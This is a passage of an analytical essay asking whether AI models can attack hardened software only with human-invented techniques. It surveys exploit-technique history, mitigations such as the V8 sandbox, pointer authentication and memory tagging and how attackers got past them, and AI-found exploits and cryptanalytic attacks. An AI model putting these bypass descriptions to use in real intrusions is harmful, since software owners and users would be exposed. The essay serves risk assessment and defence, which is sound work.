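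Format-string flaws already existed in programs, so the new technique had a quick effect. In *FormatGuard*, Cowan, Barringer and colleagues counted dozens of these vulnerabilities between June 2000 and the paper's publication in 2001. In January 2001, a worm called Ramen was already spreading automatically through such flaws in three Linux programs. Searching code for unsafe calls to a printing function didn't find every case, because programmers often wrapped the printing function in a function of their own, sometimes in a different file, as Shankar (2001) explained in *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities*.

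Publication also helped defenders. Cowan and colleagues offered a small patch to the C library that gave general protection against format-string attacks, and compilers later began to warn programmers about code that could contain these flaws. The technique was very productive for a few years, but its success led programmers to remove most of the flaws it exploited, which are now uncommon in well-maintained software.

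### Request smuggling

HTTP request smuggling had a much slower start. When a website puts one server in front of another, the front server often passes many visitors' requests through a single shared connection, so both servers must agree on where each request ends. HTTP provides more than one way to state a request's length. If the servers follow different ones, the back server may treat the end of an attacker's request as the start of the next visitor's, which lets the attacker interfere with what that visitor sends or receives.

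Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin, at the security company Watchfire, described this in 2005. They gave several ways to make servers interpret the same request differently, and showed that an attacker could use them to plant false pages in a cache or get past a firewall. The method then saw little use for 14 years. It was reputed to be difficult, and a careless test could disrupt the site for real visitors. Régis Leroy kept finding flaws of this kind in server software and presented them at a hacking conference in 2016, but most testers still ignored them.

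Kettle revived the idea in August 2019 under the name "desync attacks". The basic flaw was the one from 2005, but Kettle added more ways to cause disagreements and a fairly safe way to detect the flaw, by checking whether a server paused to wait for data that would never arrive. Kettle also presented a series of attacks on live websites, including one that could capture passwords from PayPal's login page, and released a free tool for finding the flaw so testers could use the method immediately.

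By the standard for a new technique, Kettle's 2019 work mostly extended published work, but it had far more practical effect than the original paper. The web had also changed by then, with many more sites putting another company's servers in front of their own. As this case shows, a technique can be public for years before anyone makes it useful. A model that reads old papers and tests their ideas against current software might therefore accomplish a lot without being especially original.

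### Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors, in January 2018. A modern processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and an attacker can detect these traces by timing later reads. Designers had assumed that discarded work could do no harm.

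Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, because the affected processors could start working with forbidden data before the permission check took effect. Spectre caused the processor to guess wrongly about what another program would do next, in a way that revealed that program's secrets. Meltdown affected mainly Intel chips, but Spectre worked on processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, which were in almost every computer and phone in use.

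Both parts of the attack already existed. Processors had worked ahead in this way since the 1990s, and academics had stolen encryption keys by timing the cache since the mid-2000s. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh published an attempt to combine the two to read the operating system's memory. His result was negative, but he saw signs that the processor kept working after a forbidden read. By then, Jann Horn of Google had told the manufacturers about a working attack.

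Horn and teams at the German company Cyberus Technology and Graz University of Technology in Austria found Meltdown independently of one another. Horn and a group around the cryptographer Paul Kocher separately found Spectre. The researchers published demonstration code with the disclosure or soon after it, and other groups spent the next few years finding related flaws. Criminals seem to have made little use of any of these flaws, presumably because they had easier ways to steal the same information.

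### How many inventors?

| Technique | From first hint to general method | Who was involved | What it opened | In tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reuse | 1997 to 2007 | Eight people whom Roemer and colleagues credit, including Shacham | Programs on at least six processor families | Krahmer's own tool in 2005, a commercial one by 2010 |
| Format strings | 1990 to 2000 | A handful of people posting separately | Dozens of C programs within about a year | A worm within seven months of the WU-FTPD exploit |
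| Request smuggling | 2005 to 2019 | Four people at one company, then Leroy and Kettle | Websites that use several servers in a row | The day Kettle published |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Mid-2000s to 2018 | Four groups | Almost all modern processors | Demonstration code at about the time of disclosure |

This history offers a good deal of support for the idea of a human bottleneck. All four methods took about ten years or more to develop from the first relevant observation, while thousands of capable people worked in the field. The same few people also appear repeatedly. Newsham contributed to both code reuse and format strings. In July 2000 Solar Designer published a general method for exploiting overflows outside the stack, in a message that Meer describes as fairly low key. If invention depended only on effort, we would expect a longer and more varied list of names.

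Spectre and Meltdown suggest the opposite. Several groups reached the same idea within months of each other, so it was probably within reach of anyone who knew the recent literature and thought to try. The Graz team had already published a defence against a less serious problem in 2017, and it turned out to block Meltdown too. But the main parts had been public for a decade before anyone combined them, so being within reach was clearly not enough for someone to find the idea.

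### How many users?

Once return-oriented programming was published, nobody had to invent it again. An exploit writer could read Shacham's paper after 2007, take a course after 2010, and run a program like Q after 2011. A language model doesn't need to reinvent the technique either. It may have learned it in training, as models apparently had with Kettle's research. If a technique is too recent to have been in the training data, a user can give the model the paper.

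A published technique can even defeat a defence whose designers had never heard of it. In February 2002 Microsoft released a protection against stack overflows that closely resembled an earlier one called StackGuard, though Microsoft said it had developed its version independently. According to Meer's timeline, the consulting firm Cigital published a way around Microsoft's protection the next day. Cigital said its attacks were neither new nor especially difficult, because people had already written about similar attacks on StackGuard.

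The bottleneck argument therefore depends on defenders closing off published techniques faster than people publish new ones. Defenders managed this with format strings, where a compiler could warn about the mistake, but took much longer with code reuse. The voting machine's designers could not realistically respond to a technique that appeared two decades after they finished, and some of the machines were still in use when Checkoway and colleagues attacked one.

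If inventors stopped publishing, models would have fewer new methods to learn from. Many of the people in this history published to get defenders to act or to earn credit, and both motives could weaken if every attacker with a capable model could use each paper immediately. But secrecy would also leave defenders less able to prepare, and attackers could still use the techniques that are already public.

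### The inventions that nobody remembers

These four cases are famous because they succeeded, so they make new techniques look more powerful than they usually are. For every technique like return-oriented programming, there may have been hundreds of ideas that worked on one program or none. Fogh's negative result is well known mainly because others succeeded shortly afterwards. A history written in 2018 would probably have left out request smuggling, which then looked like a clever idea with few uses.

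Hindsight also makes the delays seem longer. Newsham's message looks like the first hint of return-oriented programming because we know what came later. Readers in 1997 saw one opinion among many in an argument about a Linux patch, and they had little reason to pursue it while return-to-libc worked well enough. So the ten years between Newsham and Shacham may be due more to a lack of demand than to the difficulty of the idea.

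The record of who invented what is also poor. Meer complains of bad record-keeping and a disregard for attribution, and warns that academic papers often credit the wrong people for techniques that first appeared informally. His timeline relies almost entirely on sources in English. It also includes a 2003 document in which the developers of PaX, a set of Linux defences, described attacks that other people rediscovered years later. So more people could invent techniques than received credit, perhaps many more.

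Some new techniques left little trace because defenders blocked them before most people had heard of them. In 2006 the PaX developers knew that attackers were privately exploiting bugs that made the Linux kernel follow an empty address, which most programmers thought caused only a harmless crash. An exploit of this general kind had existed since at least 1994. The developers added a protection that stopped the whole family of attacks on systems that had it. They did not announce it, because they did not want to draw attention to the method before users had the defence.

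The lack of records of failed attempts matters most for predictions about AI. If a human researcher needs to try a hundred bad ideas to find a good one, and each takes a week to test, inventions will be rare even if no single step requires genius. A system that can test ideas in minutes would face the same odds but find a good idea much sooner. Hardly anyone published their bad ideas, so we can't tell from the public history whether inventions were rare because they took many attempts or because they required genius.

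## Do hardened targets need techniques that nobody has published?

If invention is rare, that limits attackers only when they need a new technique. The argument for a human bottleneck is that defenders eventually block every published technique on a hardened target, and that attackers then need a new one to get through. Chrome's JavaScript engine offers the best support for both claims.

### The V8 sandbox

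V8 is the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript in web pages. In April 2024 the V8 developers wrote that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 had started with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and that 60% of the flaws were in V8. The usual remedies for memory corruption don't help V8 much, because it translates JavaScript into machine code while the page is running, and a logical mistake in the translation can produce machine code that corrupts memory. Rewriting V8 in a language that prevents memory errors would not stop this, because the language's protections would cover V8's own code but not the machine code it generates.

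The developers therefore tried to contain the damage by giving V8's objects their own region of memory, called the V8 sandbox. This adds a layer inside the sandbox that surrounds the whole process. The developers assume that an attacker can already read and change everything in this region, and try to keep the attacker from reaching anything outside it.

Attackers used to escape the region through raw pointers, which are full memory addresses. If an object in the region contained one, the attacker could change it to point anywhere. Since the redesign, V8 refers to anything inside the region by its distance from the region's start, and no distance it can store leads outside. It refers to anything outside by a position in a table that the attacker can't edit, so the attacker can at most pick a different entry. The changes slow typical workloads by about 1% or less.

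In *Let the Cache Cache and Let the WebAssembly Assemble*, a 2024 Black Hat conference talk, Bochin, Yan and Qu report that every existing way out of the V8 sandbox had relied on raw pointers. The sandbox version in Chrome 123 removed all of these pointers, "killing all the publicly available techniques and their potential variants". Attackers therefore could not revive a blocked technique by swapping in another component.

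The three researchers, who worked at the security company Palo Alto Networks, then invented a new technique to escape, as we would expect from the argument. The technique, called field confusion, involves WebAssembly, a second kind of code that web pages can run. It helped them win at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Vancouver against both Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, which also uses V8. But only part of their exploit chain was new. The flaw that first corrupted V8's memory was closely related to one that Sergei Glazunov of Google had reported in August 2023, and it got around the fix for that flaw.

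It is less clear that later attackers also needed new techniques. The V8 developers describe a way out of the sandbox as an additional vulnerability, and they reported that nearly all of those found so far were trivial errors of familiar kinds. In their example, code outside the sandbox trusts a number stored inside it. That was reasonable until the developers started assuming that an attacker could change the number, and adding a check fixes it. An attacker could therefore look for the same known kind of flaw in other code outside the sandbox. The developers had only a few examples, and they hoped that such flaws would be easier to prevent than the ones in V8 itself. These flaws may well have become scarce since then, but a defence that stops every published technique can still fail because of an ordinary bug.

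The V8 sandbox remains unfinished. Samuel Groß, who leads the work on it, still listed hardware support as a future improvement in January 2026 (*The V8 Sandbox*). In June the security company Deepwatch reported that attackers were exploiting a memory-corruption flaw in V8, the fifth Chrome zero-day exploited in real attacks that year. Reports like this identify the flaw but not the method, so they don't show whether the attackers needed a new technique to escape the sandbox.

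### Control-flow integrity and its answers

Control-flow integrity is a defense that checks where a program is about to jump, so it works against return-oriented programming and other attacks that redirect the program. The most general way around it is a data-only attack, such as changing the record of who is an administrator. Even the most precise check on jumps can't catch this, because the program still follows a path its developers allowed.

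Data-only attacks are already known, so an attacker does not have to invent a technique when a target blocks return-oriented programming. The attacker still has to find a value worth changing and a way to change it, which can take a lot of work and differs from program to program.

Attacking a component built without control-flow integrity is easier than defeating that check. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious image files aimed at Samsung phones. Recent phones are normally considered hardened targets, but Samsung's own image-reading library had no control-flow integrity and ran inside a system service without a sandbox. By exploiting a single flaw in the library, attackers could reach all the images and videos in the phone's shared media store. They needed some tricks to deal with address randomization but met no other significant obstacle.

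An attacker can also defeat the check itself. Apple's version, pointer authentication, has been in its phone chips since 2018. It attaches a short cryptographic signature to a stored address, and an address with the wrong signature is useless to the attacker. Apple acknowledged a weakness in the original design in its September 2025 post *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. When the processor worked ahead and checked a signature early, the timing depended on whether the signature was right, so an attacker could find the correct one by measuring the timing. Spectre, published in January 2018, relied on the same kind of leak, so anyone who had read about it had a good idea of where to look for a weakness in pointer authentication, even though the defense was new.

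### Memory tagging

Memory tagging is meant to stop an attack at the moment of corruption, before the attacker has a useful primitive. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows access only if the program presents that tag. A program crashes if it writes past the end of a block into a neighbour, which has a different tag, or if it uses an old reference to a block that the system has since reused and retagged.

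How well memory tagging works depends heavily on the details. Arm published its specification in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs, and Apple judged it too weak to use against attackers. In one mode, the processor reports a violation only after a delay, which gives an attacker time to act. The original design also left some memory, such as global variables, without tags or checks. Academic researchers have used timing attacks to leak the tags on Google's Pixel phones, which defeats the protection in both Chrome and the Linux kernel. The V8 developers expected tagging to do little for a JavaScript engine, because a web page's own code can carry out such attacks and V8's shortened pointers have no room for a tag.

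Apple spent five years on a stronger version, which it released with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. This version reports violations immediately. It combines tags with memory allocators that keep different types of data apart, and it includes several measures to keep the tags secret. It covers the kernel and more than 70 processes.

Apple's test of this system is the strongest evidence for the first premise. The company's attack team took exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones and tried to rebuild them on the protected system. Normally, when a vendor fixes one memory-corruption flaw, the attacker can substitute another and keep the rest of the chain. Here, the defence blocked so many steps that no replacement flaw made any of the chains work again. The team also tried the recent flaws it thought most likely to survive, and the few effects that remained were unreliable.

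Apple was testing its own product, and its failure to rebuild old chains doesn't prove that nobody could build another from known parts. Some flaws do survive, such as an overflow that stays within a single block, where everything has the same tag, though Apple calls these extremely rare. In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced a data-only exploit, built with a model's help, that survives the Mac version of the defence. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published that July after Apple had fixed the flaws, compares Apple's protections to a mesh of overlapping filters. If that comparison is right, an attacker may be able to get through without inventing a technique, by searching many flaws for an unusual one that the filters miss, though that search is hard work.

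### What attackers used in real attacks

If hardened targets usually required new techniques, we would expect to see many new ones in the attacks that investigators catch. Stone expected this too and was a little surprised by how ordinary the 58 zero-days of 2021 were. Thirty-nine were memory-corruption flaws, mostly of well-known kinds. All 14 Chrome zero-days were in components that researchers or attackers had targeted before. Two of the Android zero-days were in the Linux kernel, and Linux developers had known about both before attackers used them on phones. One had come up on a Linux mailing list in 2016. Somebody wrote a fix then, but nobody submitted it, and the flaw stayed until 2021.

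The two zero-days that Stone singled out were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through Apple's iMessage that did not require the victim to click on anything. It began with a flaw in an image decoder. Browser exploits can use JavaScript to do calculations during the attack, but an image has no programming language, so FORCEDENTRY's makers built a substitute from the simple logical operations that the image format uses to combine parts of a picture. They arranged more than 70,000 of these operations into a small working computer, which then ran the next stage of the attack. Return-oriented programming similarly builds a computer out of parts made for another purpose. Stone offered FORCEDENTRY as an example of what attackers would have to do routinely if defences were good enough.

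Later reviews found similar patterns. Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days used in real attacks in 2022, and 17 of them were variants of previously reported flaws. More than 20% of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the previous two years. Google also noted that the major browsers had added new defences, which may have led attackers to choose other targets.

By 2025 that shift was large. Charrier and colleagues in Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days that year, 43 of them in business products. Almost half of those 43 were in security and networking equipment, where common flaws included missing input checks and faulty checks on what a user was allowed to do. Attackers can often exploit such flaws without corrupting memory, so most of the mitigations described above don't apply. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the total, which the group takes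 as a sign that hardening works.

So hardening browsers seems to have stopped many attackers, but they moved to easier targets instead of inventing new techniques. The same thing happened within Windows. In 2019, one component accounted for 75% of the zero-days used against Windows, but most of those targeted older versions, because Microsoft had been locking the component down in Windows 10. As the older versions went out of support, attackers moved to other components, and by 2021 the component's share had fallen to 20%. Even those who still attacked browsers in 2025 avoided the strongest part. In every browser sandbox escape from that year that Charrier and colleagues examined, the attackers went through the operating system or the graphics hardware and its software, rather than exploiting a flaw in the sandbox itself.

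### Evidence that some attackers do invent

Attackers do seem to need unpublished techniques for phones. Charrier and colleagues write that spyware companies have found novel techniques to get past new security boundaries, and that several exploit chains discovered in 2025 needed three or more flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) details the Coruna kit, whose 23 exploits make up five full chains for attacking iPhones. The most advanced of these exploits use techniques and mitigation bypasses that were not public.

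Five of the 23 bypass pointer authentication, and none of them is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Together they cover versions of Apple's phone software from September 2019 to December 2023. The kit's developers gave two of them one code name and the other three another, and added version numbers to tell most of them apart. If a shared code name means a shared basic idea, as it seems to, then two ideas, each adapted as Apple changed its software, were enough to bypass pointer authentication for more than four years.

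For iPhones in that period, the second premise looks roughly right. An attacker who knew only the published methods would have had trouble getting past pointer authentication on an up-to-date phone, and the people who managed it had a method that others lacked. But they may have had other options and preferred an unpublished method because Apple was less likely to notice and block it.

But the techniques spread beyond their inventors. Google's investigators first saw parts of the Coruna kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same framework on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year the whole kit was on a large number of fake Chinese finance websites, where criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency. Nobody knows how it spread. The kit includes reusable modules for getting past mitigations,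 which Google warns its new owners can combine with newly found flaws. Coruna doesn't work on the latest version of iOS, but its later users could attack the many out-of-date phones without inventing anything.

### What detected attacks leave out

Investigators can count only the attacks that somebody caught, and attacks that use familiar techniques may be easier to catch. Stone raised this possibility in the 2021 review. Attackers are clearly interested in messaging apps, but investigators had found only two zero-days in them since 2014, and none in the chips that handle a phone's Wi-Fi and mobile connections. Charrier and colleagues also suspect that detected browser attacks fell partly because attackers have become better at hiding.

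A second and more important gap here is that Stone could usually see only the flaw, not the method attackers used to exploit it. Investigators had published samples of only five of the 58 exploits. The evidence that attackers mostly relied on old ideas is therefore strong for kinds of flaw but much weaker for exploitation techniques, which are what the bottleneck argument concerns. An exploit can stay hidden long after its flaw is known. One of Coruna's flaws was already on record as a zero-day that Apple had fixed in January 2024, more than a year before Google captured the exploit for it.

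Despite these gaps, the evidence that many targets can be broken into with known methods is solid. If an attacker breaks into a product with familiar methods, that product did not require a new technique, however many other attacks went undetected. But the evidence that new techniques are rare on the hardest targets is weak, because attackers of those targets have the most reason to hide their methods and the most money to do so.

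### Barriers and friction

Whether a published technique still works also depends on whether the mitigation is a hard barrier or only adds friction. Carlini and colleagues expect mitigations that only add friction to become weaker against models.

Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, which they attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. But starting from an ordinary user account on the same machine, it built nearly a dozen working exploits, each chaining two to four flaws. A local attacker, who can run programs and interact with the kernel in far more ways than a remote one, presumably has more flaws to combine and more chances to learn where things are in memory.

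The remote failures show that the defences held against this model, but not that it needed a new technique. A suitable second flaw, such as one that leaks an address over the network, might have been enough.

The model did break into FreeBSD, another operating system, over a network, but the main defences were missing. A compiler check that often stops this kind of overflow did not cover the flawed function, and FreeBSD does not randomize where its kernel sits in memory. The remaining obstacles mostly made the attack laborious. The attack, a standard piece of return-oriented programming, was about five times too long for the available space, so the model split it across several messages. A person could have done this too, but would probably have found it tedious.

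The same mitigation can stop attackers on one target and only slow them down on another. Arm's memory tags have only 16 possible values, so a blind guess is right about once in 16 tries. If the target is a background service that quietly restarts after each crash, an attacker can keep guessing. If it is a phone's kernel, the first wrong guess will probably crash the phone and may alert the owner or the manufacturer. Defenders can therefore make the same mitigation more effective by limiting the number of guesses an attacker gets.

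Only mitigations that stop published techniques from working support the argument for a human bottleneck. If a mitigation only slows attackers down, a published technique still works for anyone who keeps at it, and models can now do that tedious work with little human effort.

### A chain with four layers

One missing technique could matter a great deal, but it might not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker must get past four layers of defence, and for each layer there is a published technique that works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The attacker then gets past all four about 66% of the time.

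| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Published techniques for all four layers | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 66% |
| A more skilful attacker, same techniques | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 96% |
| The skilful attacker, but no technique for one layer | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0 | 0% |
| One layer is only tedious: each try works 5% of the time, and the attacker makes 50 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.92 | 67% |
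| Another route avoids the blocked layer | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 73% |
| Someone invents a technique for the blocked layer | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 66% |

The third row shows the bottleneck argument at its strongest. Better execution raises the attacker's chance of success from 66% to 96% when every layer has a known technique, but it doesn't help when one layer has none. Models that only got better at carrying out published methods would never get into this target.

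The fourth and fifth rows show the main ways the argument can fail. Fifty tries at a tedious layer help the attacker as much as a new technique would, if the tries are independent and failure carries no penalty. A route around the blocked layer, such as the Samsung image library, helps slightly more because the attacker has one fewer layer to get through.

The last row shows how much a new technique can help an attacker. If 200 products share the blocked layer, the attacker can break into none of them until someone invents a technique for it. After that, the attacker can expect to break into about 131, as can anyone else who learns the technique, until defenders respond. Bochin and colleagues' Pwn2Own entry was a small example, because their work succeeded against two companies' browsers.

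Defenders can make each invention less valuable by blocking two layers instead of one, because the attacker then has no chance of success without a second invention. This is a good reason to build overlapping defences like Apple's, even if each will eventually fail.

### Which targets need an invention

The second premise holds for a target only if every route to what the attacker wants goes through the same layer, and known techniques can't get past that layer however many times the attacker tries. The layer must also have no ordinary flaws that would let someone through, and the owner must have installed the latest updates.

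The newest iPhones probably come closest to requiring an unpublished technique. Apple's failed attempts to rebuild old chains suggest that attackers who rely on memory corruption need either a new technique or a very unusual flaw. The V8 sandbox also required an unpublished technique when its developers removed the last raw pointers, at least judging by the public techniques. It may still require one today, depending on how many ordinary flaws remain in the code around it. iPhones with pointer authentication seem to have required one for much of the time from 2019 to 2023, although spyware companies already had their own ways to bypass it.

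Most other targets can be attacked without unpublished techniques. Business networking equipment often lacks basic checks. A phone that is a year behind on updates is open to methods that its manufacturer has since blocked. Many products with modern mitigations contain a component that somebody forgot to protect, or rely mainly on making attacks tedious. An AI system that could only apply published techniques would still be a serious threat to all of these targets.

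## Is there a reason in principle why models could only recombine?

For the newest iPhones and the few other targets that may require an unpublished technique, the argument for a human bottleneck depends on its third premise, that language models only recombine what people have published. Current models might fail to invent techniques for temporary reasons. The premise would be much stronger if the way people build or train models prevented them from ever inventing one.

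### Reasons for doubt

The most general argument is that a language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. This training rewards it for giving a high probability to what people wrote, and nobody has yet written about a new technique. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology answered this argument only for ordinary security work, not for the hardest targets.

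If Payer is right that AI agents get their skill from published work, they should be weakest against the newest mitigations, because hardly anyone has written about how to attack them.

Some expertise never gets written down. The unnamed researcher in the Ptaceks' essay made this point about techniques, and it applies at least as well to judgement. An expert with the intuition that Devansh describes might be unable to write it down.

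The last argument uses the Ptaceks' own point against them. They note that an agent can check whether a finished exploit works, but a half-formed technique does not work yet. If the verifier returns only success or failure, an idea that is nearly right gets the same result as a hopeless one.

Of these arguments, only the one about training is about novelty. The arguments about new mitigations and unwritten expertise are about missing information, and the argument about half-formed ideas is about missing feedback. People face both problems too. When Bochin and colleagues attacked the V8 sandbox, they had no published escape to copy, but they could read V8's source code and try things out.

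### What training on likely text implies

A model trained to predict text can still produce unusual ideas, because it gives every possible continuation some probability, however small. If a good idea has a probability of 0.001, someone who asks 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Finding the idea then takes many attempts and a way to pick it out from the other answers.

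The number of attempts needed grows very quickly when an idea takes several unlikely steps. To use invented numbers again, suppose a technique takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. The model needs about ten billion attempts on average if the verifier checks only whether all ten steps are right, but only about 100 attempts at single steps if it gets feedback after each one. Real inventions don't divide into steps so neatly, but the difference is large enough to matter anyway. The argument from training is therefore strong only where an idea needs several unlikely steps and there is no feedback on partial ideas.

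Prediction is also only the first stage of training. AI companies then train models on tasks with checkable answers and reward them for passing the check, so an unusual solution that passes gets the same reward as a familiar one.

Theory doesn't settle the question, so it makes sense to look at what models have done. Exploitation is a poor place to start, because attackers keep so many methods secret that it is hard to tell whether a model's technique is new. Mathematics is much better, since a model cannot recall the solution to a famous problem that nobody has solved. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and similar systems, is somewhere in between, because intelligence agencies hide their results but designers publish their systems in full and invite everyone to attack them.

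### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers included people at Leiden and the research institute CWI, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then presented an attack, found by Claude Mythos Preview, that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength.

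The scheme relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker would have to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice correspond, which is supposed to take an impractical amount of computing. A lattice can have symmetries, which are ways of moving it so that every point lands on a point. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a non-obvious symmetry would permit an attack, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice.

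The model found one and used it to speed up an exhaustive search for the key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The published demonstration took about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers had known about the attack since June. They withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum.

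One researcher supervised the work, which took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model read the literature, did the mathematics and ran experiments. One copy started on the key idea but rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. This is a small example of the feedback problem, since the project's best idea looked like a bad one for a while, and running more than one agent was enough to recover it.

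The reviewers had missed the symmetry, so the model presumably did not recall it from a published attack. But an existing theorem already showed what to look for, and the attack is specific to HAWK. On the scale of novelty used for exploits, the attack seems closer to finding a new vulnerability than to inventing a transferable technique, and all of this is compatible with belief in the human bottleneck.

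### A smaller result with a newer idea

The same model's work on the AES cipher is harder for that person to accept, although it matters less in practice. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version studied here scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin.

The best attacks on seven rounds are meet-in-the-middle attacks, which save time by storing a huge table of intermediate results and looking values up in it. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values for an unknown and look each one up. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that comes out the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker can skip the guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, which offsets some of the gain, but the model found other savings. Anthropic estimates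 that the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

No one will ever carry out the attack, because the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. But it is better evidence about invention than HAWK. The general approach came from a long line of papers, but the model came up with the fingerprint itself, and without it, the attacker has to make the guess. This resembles the requirement in Microsoft's bounty terms that a novel method be an integral and required part of an otherwise familiar exploit. Whether the fingerprint helps against other ciphers is an open question, so it may not be a transferable technique.

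Anthropic also released the model's written reasoning from the session in which it came up with the idea. The model reviewed what earlier agents had found, proposed and rejected several transformations, and then found one that worked, which it tested by mathematical argument and by computation. Nobody could run the full attack, so the model had no final signal of success and relied on checking the parts.

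The experiment also gives some support to the argument from training. Claude initially responded that nobody could improve on the published attacks, which is roughly what a well-read cryptographer would have said. It produced the useful idea only after a researcher sent several messages urging it to aim higher.

The model found the result in a week, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was far easier to check, because a program that recovers a secret key has obviously succeeded. A later attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, was easy to check for the same reason. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer, though Anthropic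 was still working out why some keys are harder to recover than others.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography in general. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack. The attack applies to structured lattices, which underlie the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Browsers and messaging apps already use ML-KEM to protect data from future quantum computers.

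Designers give lattices extra algebraic structure to make the resulting systems more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat the lattice as generic. The new algorithm, which Ryan calls "a new line of attack", exploits the structure.

The attack is significant because of how its running time grows. If the system has a fixed number k of structured blocks, each of size n, the running time is n^O(log n), which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. In a simplified comparison, if an attack took 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it took n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change would raise the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less security than expected.

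The real algorithm has far worse constants than this, and the number of operations it needs also rises steeply with k. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks before publication, called the scale of the attack "galactic". Against even the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks currently need much less computation. The standards also become stronger by adding blocks while n stays at 256, so their designers never relied on the kind of growth that the algorithm undermines. The panel still expects improvements soon and cannot tell whether these will affect the standards.

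The suspicion that structure might help an attacker predates the model's work. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, remembers asking people in 2022 why they would not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. The model added an algorithm that turns the suspicion into a proven speed-up. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that it "must" be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally. The update after publication, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, is more restrained. It describes the growth in n as much better than anyone had known how to achieve or expected, but adds that the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on k.

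By the standard for exploitation techniques, this goes further than HAWK because it applies to a family of systems. It is less clear how much of the method is original. The panel attributed the gain to the algebraic structure but did not say which of the algorithm's ideas were new and which came from earlier work.

The published successes are also a selected sample. Anthropic did report that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. But the panel urged AI companies to share much more about what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Until companies do that, outsiders can see that models sometimes have good new ideas but can't estimate how often.

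### Famous open problems

Mathematics provides better evidence of how widespread the ability is. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

The data do not support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for by testing many candidates, a bit like trying every kernel object until one works. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

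Counting solved problems doesn't show how original each solution was, so it helps to look at one that experts have reworked. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so they evidently understood the central idea well enough to restate it.

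The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation. These attacks are separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm and run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers. Because the idea has been useful elsewhere, it is fair to compare it to a transferable technique.

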